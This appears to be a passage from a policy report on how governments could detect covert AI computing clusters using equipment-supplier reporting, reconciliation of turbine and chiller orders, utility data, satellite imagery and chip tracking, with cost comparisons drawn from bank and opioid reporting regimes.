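An authority could compare the total capacity that makers ship with the total installed at known sites, and investigate any difference. This would reveal less about each customer than tracking individual machines, but it would not locate any cluster.

Suppose makers ship 50 GW of equipment a year and the authority's accounts are accurate to 2%. Even if nobody hides anything, late deliveries, spares and mistakes will typically make the authority's total differ from the makers' total by about 1 GW (one standard deviation), which is ten times the size of a 100 MW site.

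To keep false alarms to 5%, the authority must ignore any gap smaller than 1.645 times the typical error, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. To miss no more than 5% of real diversions, the hidden amount must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 times the error:

smallest detectable amount = (1.645 + 1.645) × 1 GW ≈ 3.3 GW

This much power would supply 33 sites of 100 MW each, or more than 1.6 million H100s at the earlier ratio of about 20 MW per 10,000. A single 100 MW site would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. To detect that site reliably, the authority would need accounts accurate to about 30 MW in 50 GW, or 0.06%.

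The real numbers make detection harder. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world can make 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. With the same 2% error, the smallest detectable amount would be 4 to 4.6 GW. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expects the market to grow well beyond that capacity, with 110 to 120 GW of additions a year.

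Even published company accounts are too imprecise for this purpose. GE Vernova began the second quarter of 2026 with 100 GW under contract, signed another 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. That should leave 117 GW, but the company reported 116 GW. Rounding presumably explains the 1 GW difference, which is enough to power ten 100 MW sites. Jaffe's article gives Mitsubishi's backlog as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, perhaps because the figures cover different products or dates.

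### Following each item to its site

Reconciliation avoids the problem because an error about one machine does not hide another. For large equipment, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The maker reports each item's serial number, rating and buyer.
2. The maker or carrier reports the address when the item ships, and any later owner reports a resale or move.
3. The authority matches the address to a list of known, lawful sites.
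4. It checks whether the site could need equipment of that size.
5. Officials follow up anything left over, first by asking the buyer and then with images or a visit.

If the illustrative 50 GW consisted of 500 turbines of 100 MW each, a 2% failure rate would leave ten lawful turbines that the authority could not locate. A turbine at a covert site would be the eleventh. In the national total, the ten lawful turbines would amount to 1 GW of noise. If the turbines are listed individually, officials can trace each of the ten from its last known buyer and address, leaving only the covert turbine unlocated.

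This number of machines is realistic. GE Vernova's customers ordered 52 heavy-duty and 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter, a pace of about 450 a year. The authority could compile much of its list of lawful gas plants from existing permits and commercial trackers. Transformers in storage would need their own category, because the authority could not close their records until somebody installed them.

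The fourth step matters because a covert buyer can use a lawful address. For example, a factory that needs 60 MW might receive 160 MW of turbines, and an official who checked only whether the factory existed would clear the order. The official would have to compare the turbines' ratings with the factory's consumption to notice the extra 100 MW.

It would be impractical for a national authority to track every distribution transformer, ordinary switchgear unit and small chiller, because they are numerous, cheap and easy to transfer. Reconciliation therefore suits the equipment that large sites need but leaves small sites mostly uncovered.

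### Which gaps the orders fill

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared AI computing into accounting for how known data centers are used and making sure there are no hidden ones. Order records help almost entirely with finding hidden sites, and their value depends on why utility records and satellite imagery missed a particular site.

Equipment order records should add most where a cluster generates its own power and leaves no utility records, because turbines can be ordered years before satellite images show anything. Analysts can also use orders to infer what a building is for while it is still a concrete foundation. The construction yards in Ajman looked like any other project from above, but a record of 100 MW of cooling equipment delivered to the same plot would have considerably narrowed the range of likely uses.

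Chiller orders could reveal indoor or underground cooling, which satellite images show poorly. They could also help detect sites of 20 to 50 MW, which are smaller than those covered by FERC's proposals and most satellite studies. Sites of that size can hold very large clusters of the newest chips, but covering them would require a low reporting threshold, which would bring in many more reports from lawful buyers.

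Order records would leave other gaps, because the features that make some sites look ordinary in satellite imagery and utility records also make their equipment orders look ordinary. A cluster in an old factory may reuse the factory's substation, so its operator would not need to order a large transformer. A cluster inside a working steel mill could share the mill's power supply, and the mill already has good reasons to buy electrical equipment.

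The most important gap that equipment order records share with the other sources is the user's identity. A covert operator can form one company and use it, with the same explanation, for the connection request, the permits and the equipment orders. An official who accepted the explanation on the permit will probably accept it on the order. The site may even appear on the authority's list as a lawful data center, and its transformers and chillers would then fully match that listing. Even an honest supplier could not identify the user if its customer were a power company that had not yet found one.

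The two kinds of source will therefore miss the same clusters most often when operators file convincing paperwork, and least often when operators avoid filing any. An operator who stays off the grid and applies for no permits still has to get turbines and chillers from someone, so the conditional detection rate of supplier reporting is likely to be highest for such operators.

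## The costs of supplier reporting and the alternatives to it

Supplier reports would probably add the most information about clusters that stay off the grid, but a reporting duty would cover everyone who buys the same equipment. Most of the companies bearing its costs would have no connection to AI.

### Who would bear the costs

The authority would need a law that let it demand reports, combine them with utility and permit records, and penalize suppliers that failed to file. Such laws can take many years to produce working rules. A US appropriations act for 2008 gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also be used as an explosive. DHS (2011) proposed that sellers verify every buyer. The rule was still only a proposal in June 2019, when the government published a technical study of it, according to CISA's *Ammonium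 Nitrate Security Program*.

Governments can also narrow reporting laws after they take effect. In early 2024, the US Treasury began collecting the names of companies' owners. These records would help an authority identify who owns the single-project companies that order equipment. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies' searches of the records fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. Treasury officials attributed this to lawsuits, program changes and a March 2025 rule that exempted about 99% of the entities previously required to report.

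Suppliers would have to prepare the reports, but they already hold much of the information. A transformer maker can't build and deliver a unit without knowing its rating, buyer and delivery address. Identifying the payer and the end user, and keeping a running total of a customer's smaller orders, would take more work. DHS had a similar problem with agents who collect ammonium nitrate for somebody else, because the law required vetting only for the purchaser. It proposed that sellers confirm the agent's role through the department or by speaking to the purchaser. A chiller maker could likewise ask a contractor to name its client, then ask the client to confirm the order.

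Exposing customers' plans may harm suppliers more than the paperwork does. A turbine reservation can reveal where a company intends to build years before it tells competitors or landowners. Chevron, for example, ordered its Texas turbines about two years before it announced Microsoft as the customer. A leak from the authority's database could expose such plans across the industry, so some buyers might prefer makers in countries without a reporting duty. Turbine makers run little risk of losing those buyers now, because the three largest all have years of orders waiting. They would have more reason to oppose the duty once the shortage ended.

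The main risk for lawful buyers is delay. Reporting causes none if the supplier can continue with the sale while filing the report. But if officials can hold a shipment until the buyer explains it, a month's hold at delivery could postpone the opening of the whole site, though it would hardly affect a transformer with a 128-week wait if it came soon after the order.

Governments would also face objections abroad, because many suppliers are foreign. Exiger's *EO 14421* (2026), a client alert from a supply-chain analysis company, says that imports made up more than 80% of new high-voltage transformers in the US as of 2019. The US could require importers to report what enters the country, but it would have much less power to make Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Power report sales to other countries. Germany and Japan might object to giving their companies' order books to the US, where GE Vernova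 is based. They could ask for GE Vernova's records in return, and the reporting duty would then have to be negotiated.

### What existing reporting duties cost and find

US banks already file both kinds of report that equipment suppliers might have to file. They file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks wrong, and a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. According to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that year began with a report. The IRS had not yet published the number of investigations, but *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimated it at 2,631 based on earlier years. Those figures give the rough yields below.

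| Fiscal year 2025 | Suspicious activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |
| IRS investigations that began with one | About 275 | About 28 |
| Reports per investigation | About 17,500 | About 760,000 |

Anthony, who wants Congress to abolish the system, compares the 275 IRS investigations with all 28.7 million reports. But 275 counts only the investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, and the total for all report types is about 308. That correction barely affects the argument. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out other users of the reports, which 464 agencies can search directly. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whose cases had some tie to the reports, but FinCEN does not say how many FBI cases began with one.

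By this measure, a suspicious activity report was over 40 times as likely as a currency transaction report to start an investigation. But turbines are easier to check than cash deposits, so this difference may not justify asking suppliers to report only suspicious orders. An authority could match each large turbine to a known, lawful purpose and then inspect it, which the IRS cannot do with each cash deposit. It would also have hundreds of turbines a year to follow instead of millions of deposits.

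The reports help much more with suspects investigators already know. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, at least one report named the main subject. Anthony argues that if reports are useful mainly after somebody is suspected, investigators could get the same information with a warrant. Similarly, an authority that had spotted a suspicious building in a satellite image could ask equipment makers about that address, if the law required them to keep records and answer. This would cost less than routine reporting and expose the plans of fewer customers. Routine reporting is worth its extra cost only if it reveals sites that nobody suspected, or reveals them early enough to change the outcome.

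Officials also leave most routine reports unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in ten years, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the number of reports would have been at least 90% lower every year since 2014. In 2020, GAO reported that doubling the thresholds would have reduced the number of currency transaction reports filed in 2018 by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21%, but law enforcement agencies worried about losing intelligence.

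A fixed threshold in megawatts would have the opposite problem, since it would cover too little as chips became more efficient. Adding up a buyer's smaller orders could also cause problems. Banks must combine related cash transactions in the same way, and GAO found that some banks did not understand the rule and some law enforcement agencies found large combined reports unhelpful.

Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year complying with the law, roughly 200 times FinCEN's budget of $300 million. That is about $2,060 per report, although the total also covers other duties such as customer checks and staff training. Anthony adds that some customers have lost their accounts because of the rules. Equipment makers might similarly turn away small or unfamiliar buyers to avoid trouble.

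DHS forecast a far lower cost per transaction for ammonium nitrate. It expected 5.5 to 29.3 million transactions a year and checks costing $24 million to $121 million, or just over $4 per transaction. The whole program would have cost $670.6 million over ten years, with the federal government paying 8%. DHS made these estimates for a rule it had only proposed, so they are weaker evidence than the banks' experience.

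The European Union has required sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain explosives ingredients since September 2014. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) found few accurate figures for the number of suspicious transactions and very little information on costs. Of the 273 businesses and trade bodies surveyed, 24 replied. People continued to obtain the regulated chemicals, and attacks with homemade explosives killed at least 195 people between November 2015 and May 2017. The reports may still have been useful, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevented, and the Commission concluded that the law had reduced public access to the chemicals.

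US agencies have also done little to measure how useful banks' reports are. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. An authority collecting supplier reports could avoid this problem by recording from the start which report led to which site and whether another source had already found it. Those records would let it calculate the conditional detection rate, which nobody can do today.

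### The August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment

The US government took new powers over much of the same equipment on August 26, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on foreign-made equipment for the power grid. The Federal Register lists the order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), as Executive Order 14421, but Exiger notes that the White House and early reports called it 14420.

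The order lets the Secretary of Energy block the purchase, import, transfer or installation of foreign-made equipment if the transaction involves a supplier tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue risk to the grid or an unacceptable risk to national security. A Covered Foreign Entity is a country under a US arms embargo, a country the Secretary designates, or a person controlled by such a country. Exiger expects the Energy Department to focus first on links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea.

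The Secretary can also set conditions for equipment already in use, including requirements to identify, monitor or replace it. Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* notes that utilities could face new costs as a result. The Secretary must publish any necessary rules within 120 days, by December 24, and recommend ways to inventory the risky equipment. But Trump's order does not require equipment makers to report all their customer orders, buyers and destinations.

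The order's equipment list includes generation turbines, backup generators, uninterruptible power supplies, substation transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. An inventory of these would cover much of the power equipment a cluster needs. The list does not include chillers or cooling towers, and the order excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns.

The larger difficulty for detecting clusters is that the order selects equipment by its manufacturer, while an AI authority needs to know who will use it and where. The Energy Department might never learn of a covert operator who bought GE Vernova turbines and Korean transformers. The order covers the connected transmission network and the power plants that keep it reliable, so it might also miss off-grid sites, where supplier reporting would be most valuable. An inventory of installed equipment would come too late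 to give early warning, although reviews of new purchases could come sooner.

The data could still help with reconciliation. If utilities listed the transformers in their substations, the authority could match more of the lawful equipment and spend its time on the rest. Companies will probably also improve their records. Exiger advises them to list each item's maker, model, location and installation date, and Pillsbury, a law firm, tells developers and manufacturers to start mapping their supply chains and installed equipment. Those records would make supplier reporting cheaper to introduce.

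The order's legal basis would not easily support supplier reporting. The order relies on emergency powers against foreign threats, and its prohibitions apply to transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Requiring an American chiller maker to report sales to American hospitals would probably take a new law. That law would also have to let officials use the grid inventory to look for AI clusters, since companies would have supplied the data for a different purpose.

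### How large the avoided loss must be

Supplier reporting is worth its cost in a given year if:

chance of a covert site × added detection × loss avoided > running cost + false-alarm cost

The loss avoided is the harm that the authority prevents by finding a site that would otherwise have gone undetected. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds a covert site, and that reporting costs $50 million a year. If false alarms cost nothing and reporting raises the chance of detecting a site by 2 percentage points, the loss avoided must exceed $125 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.02 ÷ 0.02) for reporting to be worth its cost. If reporting raises that chance by 36 points, the loss avoided must exceed about $7 billion.

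False alarms raise these figures. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 false alarms a year, each costing $30,000 in officials' time and delays to lawful buyers. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Added detection | Loss needed without false-alarm cost | Loss needed with $30 million in false-alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $125 billion | $200 billion |
| 6 points | $42 billion | $67 billion |
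| 36 points | $7 billion | $11 billion |

Readers will disagree most about the size of the loss. If a covert site would only let a company avoid a licensing fee, the duty would not be worth its cost in any row of the table. Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence would put the loss far above $200 billion, so for them even 2 points would justify the duty. At a loss of $1 trillion, 2 points would justify spending up to $400 million a year.

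The loss avoided also depends on what the authority can do after it finds a site. If it stopped only half the sites it found, an undetected site would have to cause twice as much harm to justify the same spending. A government that could not inspect or close a site would gain little from knowing about it.

The running cost should include what suppliers spend, which varies widely under existing reporting duties. A running cost of $50 million is $500 for each of the 100,000 orders in the earlier illustration. At just over $4 per order, DHS's estimate for ammonium nitrate checks, reporting would cost less than half a million dollars. At the banks' $2,060, it would cost $206 million, and the loss needed at 2 points would rise to over $500 billion. Supplier reporting should be cheaper than bank reporting because equipment makers have far fewer customers, but checking who really owns each buyer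 could offset much of the savings.

The rule leaves out deterrence, which could matter as much as detection. With a 90% baseline detection rate, the yearly chance that somebody builds a covert site and escapes detection is 0.2% (2% × 10%). Raising the detection rate by 2 points reduces this to 0.16%. If the duty also deterred a quarter of would-be violators, the chance would fall to 0.12% (1.5% × 8%), and the loss needed to justify $50 million a year would halve, to $62.5 billion.

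### Spending the same money on utility data or images

A government with $50 million a year could spend it on improving the baseline sources instead. It should choose whichever option would find more of the covert sites that the baseline misses, comparing the two at equal cost and for the same kind of site. The better option depends on why the baseline misses those sites. Suppose it misses ten, of which eight use grid power and two generate their own. Better utility data that exposed half of the grid-connected sites would find four, while supplier reports that exposed all the off-grid sites but no others would find two. If instead two sites used grid power and eight generated their own, utility data would find one and supplier reports would find eight.

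Utilities already collect the data, so the main expenses would be getting legal access to it, putting it in a common format and visiting suspicious customers. At Parshall's higher rate, about 7,000 US commercial buildings might have a load steady enough to justify a visit. If each visit cost $5,000 (an illustrative figure), inspecting them all would cost $35 million. For small sites on the grid, this looks like a better use of the money than supplier reporting, which would rarely cover equipment of that size.

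More satellite images would help less, at least in a country as well photographed as the US. At the lowest commercial price, $50 million would buy one set of images covering over a third of US land. Even at $300 per square kilometer, it would buy sharp images of more than 160,000 one-square-kilometer plots. Telling clusters from factories would still be harder than getting the images. Spending part of the money on analysts, or on records that narrow the search, would probably achieve more than buying further images.

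The case for spending on satellite imagery is stronger abroad, where the authority may have no legal power over utilities or suppliers. The images can also serve other purposes, such as monitoring weapons programs.

### Tracking chips instead of sites

The authority could also track the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a treaty should rely mainly on tracking chips rather than on searching for secret data centers.

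They first argue that small sites are hard to find. A state could spread a training run over twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each, and they estimate that each site would need about 6 MW. They think a state could probably hide sites of that size, including their cooling, and would accept a 30% higher cost to do so. Supplier reporting has the same weakness, because equipment orders for a 6 MW site would look much like those for a hospital or a factory.

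Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centers' power was used for work other than AI. AI's share has presumably grown since, but inspectors looking at all large data centers would still visit many with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Cooling and power equipment is an even less direct sign of AI, because most of its buyers don't run data centers.

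Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the production line. A few companies also dominate turbine manufacturing, but many more make transformers and chillers. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, and say that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic rules.

US export controls on chips provide a partial test of this approach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be enough for 29 to 160 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, but courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may not have reached China.

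Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. One method starts with the known smuggling allegations, discounts them for errors and scales them up using an assumed detection rate, with a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. But the assumed detection rate draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate can't show how often investigators catch chip smugglers.

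Most of the alleged volume comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips would equal roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. It doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips, but it emerged from comparing deliveries with known sites, the same method reconciliation would use for turbines.

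Smaller diversions are harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth about 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

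Chips are hard to track partly because buyers can hide them in shipments of other goods, which they can't do with a transformer weighing several hundred tons. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says that restricted processors often sit inside large orders covering many products and sellers. In an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS had to review over 100,000 procurement documents to identify restricted chips and the servers that would contain them. A government with NVIDIA's sales records could work much faster, but it would still lose track of chips after a resale.

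The smuggling figures are therefore evidence against relying on sales records alone, but they are not a fair test of Scher and Thiergart's proposal. Under their scheme, inspectors would count chips in data centers and install cameras, or the chips would report their own location. Export controls have mostly lacked such checks, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. C4ADS also calls for meaningful checks on end users after the sale.

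The figures also mean that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents may already be in places the US government doesn't know about. A treaty that counted only new chips as they left the factory would miss them, so somebody would still have to look for the sites where they run. Orders for new power and cooling equipment could help find those sites, unless the chips had gone into data centers that already had enough power and cooling.

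Chip and equipment records would be more useful together. According to the indictment, the company that received the Supermicro servers did not have the capacity to store or use them all. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were shipped. The servers alone would need around 100 MW, even if each chip drew no more power than an H100. An authority with both sets of records could have asked where a company without that much power intended to run them. It could also ask why a buyer with 100 MW of new turbines and chillers had declared no chips.

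## When supplier reporting would expose a company hiding a cluster at home

When a company hides a cluster in its own country, the government can order utilities, permit offices and equipment makers to answer questions. Suppose the law requires companies to register any cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more (an illustrative threshold), and one company secretly builds a larger one. It can lie to officials about the site, but it can't control the utility's meters or keep aircraft from flying over the site.

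The US has considered similar duties. Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* describes a Commerce Department proposal to require reports on advanced AI models and computing clusters. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. The survey is meant to measure power use, and a covert operator would presumably not return the form. But the answers would give an AI authority a good list of lawful sites, if the law let the authority see them.

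A fine alone might not deter the company. The law firm King & Spalding describes a US bill that would require annual reports on large data centers and fine companies up to $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year, for knowingly failing to comply. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, the servers for 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion, so the maximum fine would add about 2% to that cost each year. The cases below therefore assume that the authority can also close the site.

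### Four kinds of covert site

The table applies the formula for added detection to four kinds of site. The baseline rate is the share of covert sites that the baseline sources expose before the chips start running, assuming the authority collects utility data. All percentages are illustrative.

| Covert site | Baseline rate | Conditional rate | Added detection | Would an order be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
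| 100 MW campus on the grid | 95% | 30% | 1.5 points | Rarely |
| 100 MW site with its own turbines | 60% | 60% | 24 points | Often |
| 32 MW cluster inside a large factory | 50% | 20% | 10 points | Sometimes |
| Many small sites | 30% | 2% | 1.4 points | Almost never |

If the cluster is on a campus connected to the grid, the utility knows that someone wants 100 MW, and satellites can photograph the substation and cooling equipment. The company's best option is to lie about what the site is. If it claims to be building a factory, an official can check that claim against the images or visit. If it admits to building a data center but lies about the chips, its orders for transformers and chillers will look normal. When the grid queue is short, the company may order transformers eleven months before it requests a connection. But the request still arrives about two years before start-up, which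 is enough time to inspect, so the earlier notice would seldom change the outcome.

Supplier reporting is most likely to be decisive when a site runs on its own turbines and has no grid connection. Such a site leaves no utility records, and the operator may have avoided applying for an air permit. Satellite images would show turbines and cooling units a few months before start-up, but only to an analyst looking at the right plot. A reported turbine order could provide the address, and without it the authority might have no reason to look there.

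The 24-point gain depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that the company buys new turbines. If it leases existing ones, as xAI did in Memphis, and the lessor doesn't have to report, the conditional rate might fall to 20% and the gain to 8 points. The second is that the authority has no records of gas deliveries. At the fuel consumption of the larger Memphis turbines, a 100 MW plant burns about 970 million British thermal units an hour, so its pipeline company would know it had a very large new customer. A government that can compel utilities to hand over records can presumably compel pipeline companies too. If gas records raised the baseline rate to 85%, supplier reports would add 9 points instead of 24, and only 3 points if the company also leased its turbines.

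**A cluster inside a large factory.** Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would need at least 4,000 square meters for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling. A refinery or steel mill could easily spare that much space, which is less than a soccer field. By sharing the factory's substation, the operator would also avoid a connection request and a large transformer order. About half of the fifty or so US sites that could absorb the load generate their own power, so a utility meter would show only part of their consumption. If the factory cut production to make room for the cluster, the cut would appear in production statistics and emissions reports, though perhaps too late to help.

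Supplier reporting might add only one new record, an order for 32 MW of chillers. That record would be useful if an official asked what the factory needed the chillers for, but a large factory can often give a believable answer. If the authority instead inspected all fifty factories, and that raised the baseline detection rate to 95%, supplier reports would add just one percentage point.

Cryptocurrency mines are a harder version of this case because they already run day and night and have substations and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Parshall leaves mines out of the analysis, assuming that a treaty would make their operators declare them. A domestic law would need to do the same, because replacing mining machines with AI chips would not much change a site's metered power use or its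 appearance in satellite images. Equipment orders would help reveal the switch only if the new chips needed different cooling.

**Many small sites.** A company could run 10²⁶ calculations over two years on 18 sites of 128 H100s. Each site would draw only about 0.2 MW, so a supplier would have nothing to report. Parshall estimates that about 1,600 random inspections a year would probably find one of the 18 sites within two years. Equipment records could help detect larger sites if one buyer ordered for all of them and suppliers had to add up each customer's orders. For example, twelve sites of 3.3 MW would need about 40 MW of cooling in total, which would exceed any sensible threshold.

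A company's choice among these sites depends partly on its deadline. To keep up with competitors at today's pace, it would need over 100,000 H100s and about 170 MW, as described earlier. Splitting that across 3.3 MW sites would take about fifty host businesses, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand US businesses are large enough. Fewer than 60 random inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site, if inspectors recognized it. A company in a hurry would probably do better with one large site and its own turbines, and supplier reports help most in that case.

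That reasoning weakens as chips improve. The same computing capacity on NVIDIA's Rubin chips would need about 28 MW, which could fit inside one of the fifty large factories.

### The argument that utility data are enough

A government with these powers may not need supplier reports. It can make every utility list its large customers, compare the list with the registered clusters and visit the sites it can't explain. Large sites are also easy to see in satellite imagery, while small ones would escape both the imagery and supplier reports. By this argument, the reporting duty would burden many lawful buyers to find clusters that the authority would have found anyway.

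This is mostly right for sites on the grid, and new rules are making it more so. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, created a registration class for computing sites. The class covers sites with at least 20 MW of capacity at a single connection point of 60 kilovolts or more, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to EIA's regular electricity statistics.

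The argument fails for sites that generate all their own power, because the NERC and FERC registers cover only grid-connected customers. EIA's survey could include off-grid data centers, but it relies on operators to answer honestly. Permits may not reveal these sites either, because a regulator can exempt a site's turbines from permitting, as Mississippi's did for xAI.

Large sites may also be easier to hide than they seem. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They note that their own detection estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. They also estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a large array of cooling towers would look out of place. But a cluster of that size built with Rubin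 chips wouldn't need the towers.

If the authority can enter a finished building and switch off the chips, it doesn't need warning before construction, and finding the site a few months before start-up is soon enough. But closing a site after a company has spent billions of dollars on it would be politically difficult, and the company would have a strong incentive to fight the closure in court. A turbine order could give the authority notice 18 to 42 months before anyone cleared the land.

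However, the order would rarely justify stopping the project that early, because the buyer might be a power company that had not yet found a customer, as Chevron was in Texas. Officials would have to keep the plot on a watch list until the rest of the equipment or the chips provided more evidence. The early order would still help them in practice, because they would know which plot to photograph and when to visit it.

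The argument justifies a much narrower reporting duty than one covering all heavy power and cooling equipment. At home, a government could start with gas records and require reports only for turbines and large engines, including resales and leases. Each of the largest makers sells at most a few hundred turbines a year, so few lawful buyers would be affected. Requiring reports for transformers and chillers too would mostly duplicate records for sites on the grid, but would help confirm suspicions about off-grid sites.

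### Whether sellers notice suspicious orders

Suppliers' observations might help more than their sales records. A turbine maker's engineers discuss the project with the buyer for months and may visit the site to install the machine. They could notice that a supposed furniture factory has halls full of server racks, which would not appear on an order form. A duty to report only suspicious orders is meant to collect such observations without requiring details of every sale.

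Opioid sales are a useful comparison because US law puts both duties on sellers. Manufacturers and distributors must routinely report their transactions to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and also tell it about suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), about 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year.

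The suspicious-order reports produced far less usable information. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) found that the DEA's suspicious-order database contained reports from only eight of the about 1,400 companies the law covered. The routine database had data from about 1,100 of them, according to the Southeast Texas Record.

More than eight companies may have noticed suspicious orders. Some companies sent their reports to local DEA offices, which had no way to upload them to the database. When the inspector general asked for the missing reports, the offices couldn't find them. GAO learned that some offices kept reports in paper folders. Companies with no suspicious orders had nothing to report. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the DEA handled reports than of how well sellers recognized suspicious orders.

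Other evidence does suggest that sellers fail to report what they should. A DEA decision published in the Federal Register (2023) describes allegations that one distributor shipped about 7,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and almost 5,000 of hydrocodone between January 2014 and April 2018. The distributor filed three suspicious-order reports in that time. If the allegations are correct, it reported at most one in 4,000 of the orders it should have questioned. It may have recognized many of them and shipped them anyway because it earned money from each sale.

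Sellers can also fail to notice that a buyer is fake. GAO's investigators set up five shell companies with websites and tried to buy radioactive material using licenses forged from images they had found online. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says two vendors accepted the orders. A third order failed because somebody identified the license as fraudulent. Three orders are too few to estimate how often vendors would be fooled. But these vendors had two reasons for caution that a chiller maker usually lacks, because they were selling a dangerous material to strangers and had a license to check.

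For the quantities GAO ordered, vendors did not have to contact a regulator to confirm who the buyer was. Physics Today reports that the investigators did not try to buy larger quantities because the license and tracking rules for those were stricter. GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to verify licenses for the smaller quantities too. For turbines, the equivalent would be to have sellers check with the authority that the delivery address belongs to a known power plant or factory, instead of relying on their own impression of the buyer.

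An equipment maker would find it harder than a drug distributor to judge which orders are unusual. A pharmacy orders the same drugs every month, so a sudden increase stands out. A company building a power plant may order turbines only once, and any large order could be normal for it. Each maker also sees only its own sales. The DEA tried to solve that problem in 2018 with a tool that shows a distributor how many others supplied a customer in the previous six months and how much each sold. A similar tool for turbines and chillers could reveal a customer's building plans to every supplier it approached, so the authority would do better to match the records itself.

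Suppose, for illustration, that a turbine maker would recognize one covert order in three and report half of those it recognized. The conditional rate would be about 17%, and reports would add 7 points at an off-grid site instead of the 24 in the table. Salespeople also hesitate to report customers they have promised not to discuss. The bill that King & Spalding describes would void confidentiality clauses that restrict the disclosures it requires. A routine reporting duty could use the same provision, and it would not require the supplier to accuse anyone.

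Routine reporting doesn't work by itself either. The DEA had a database of opioid transactions for years while overdose deaths rose. GAO found that the DEA made little use of automated analysis to look for unusual patterns. In 2018, field offices sent the unit in charge of the data about 800 requests, roughly 480 of them for reports comparing one company's sales and purchases with what its trading partners had reported. These comparisons are close to reconciliation, but investigators mostly requested them for companies they had already scheduled for investigation. An authority with 72 million chiller and switchgear records might also run comparisons mostly on companies it already planned to investigate, though it could check every one of a few hundred turbines.

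The data can also arrive too late. Some companies reported to the DEA monthly and others quarterly, and the agency often waited a full year for complete information, according to DOJ OIG's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts*. A year's delay would still leave at least 30 months' warning from an order for new turbines, but only two months from a chiller order, which comes about 14 months before start-up. By then, the cooling units would already be visible from above.

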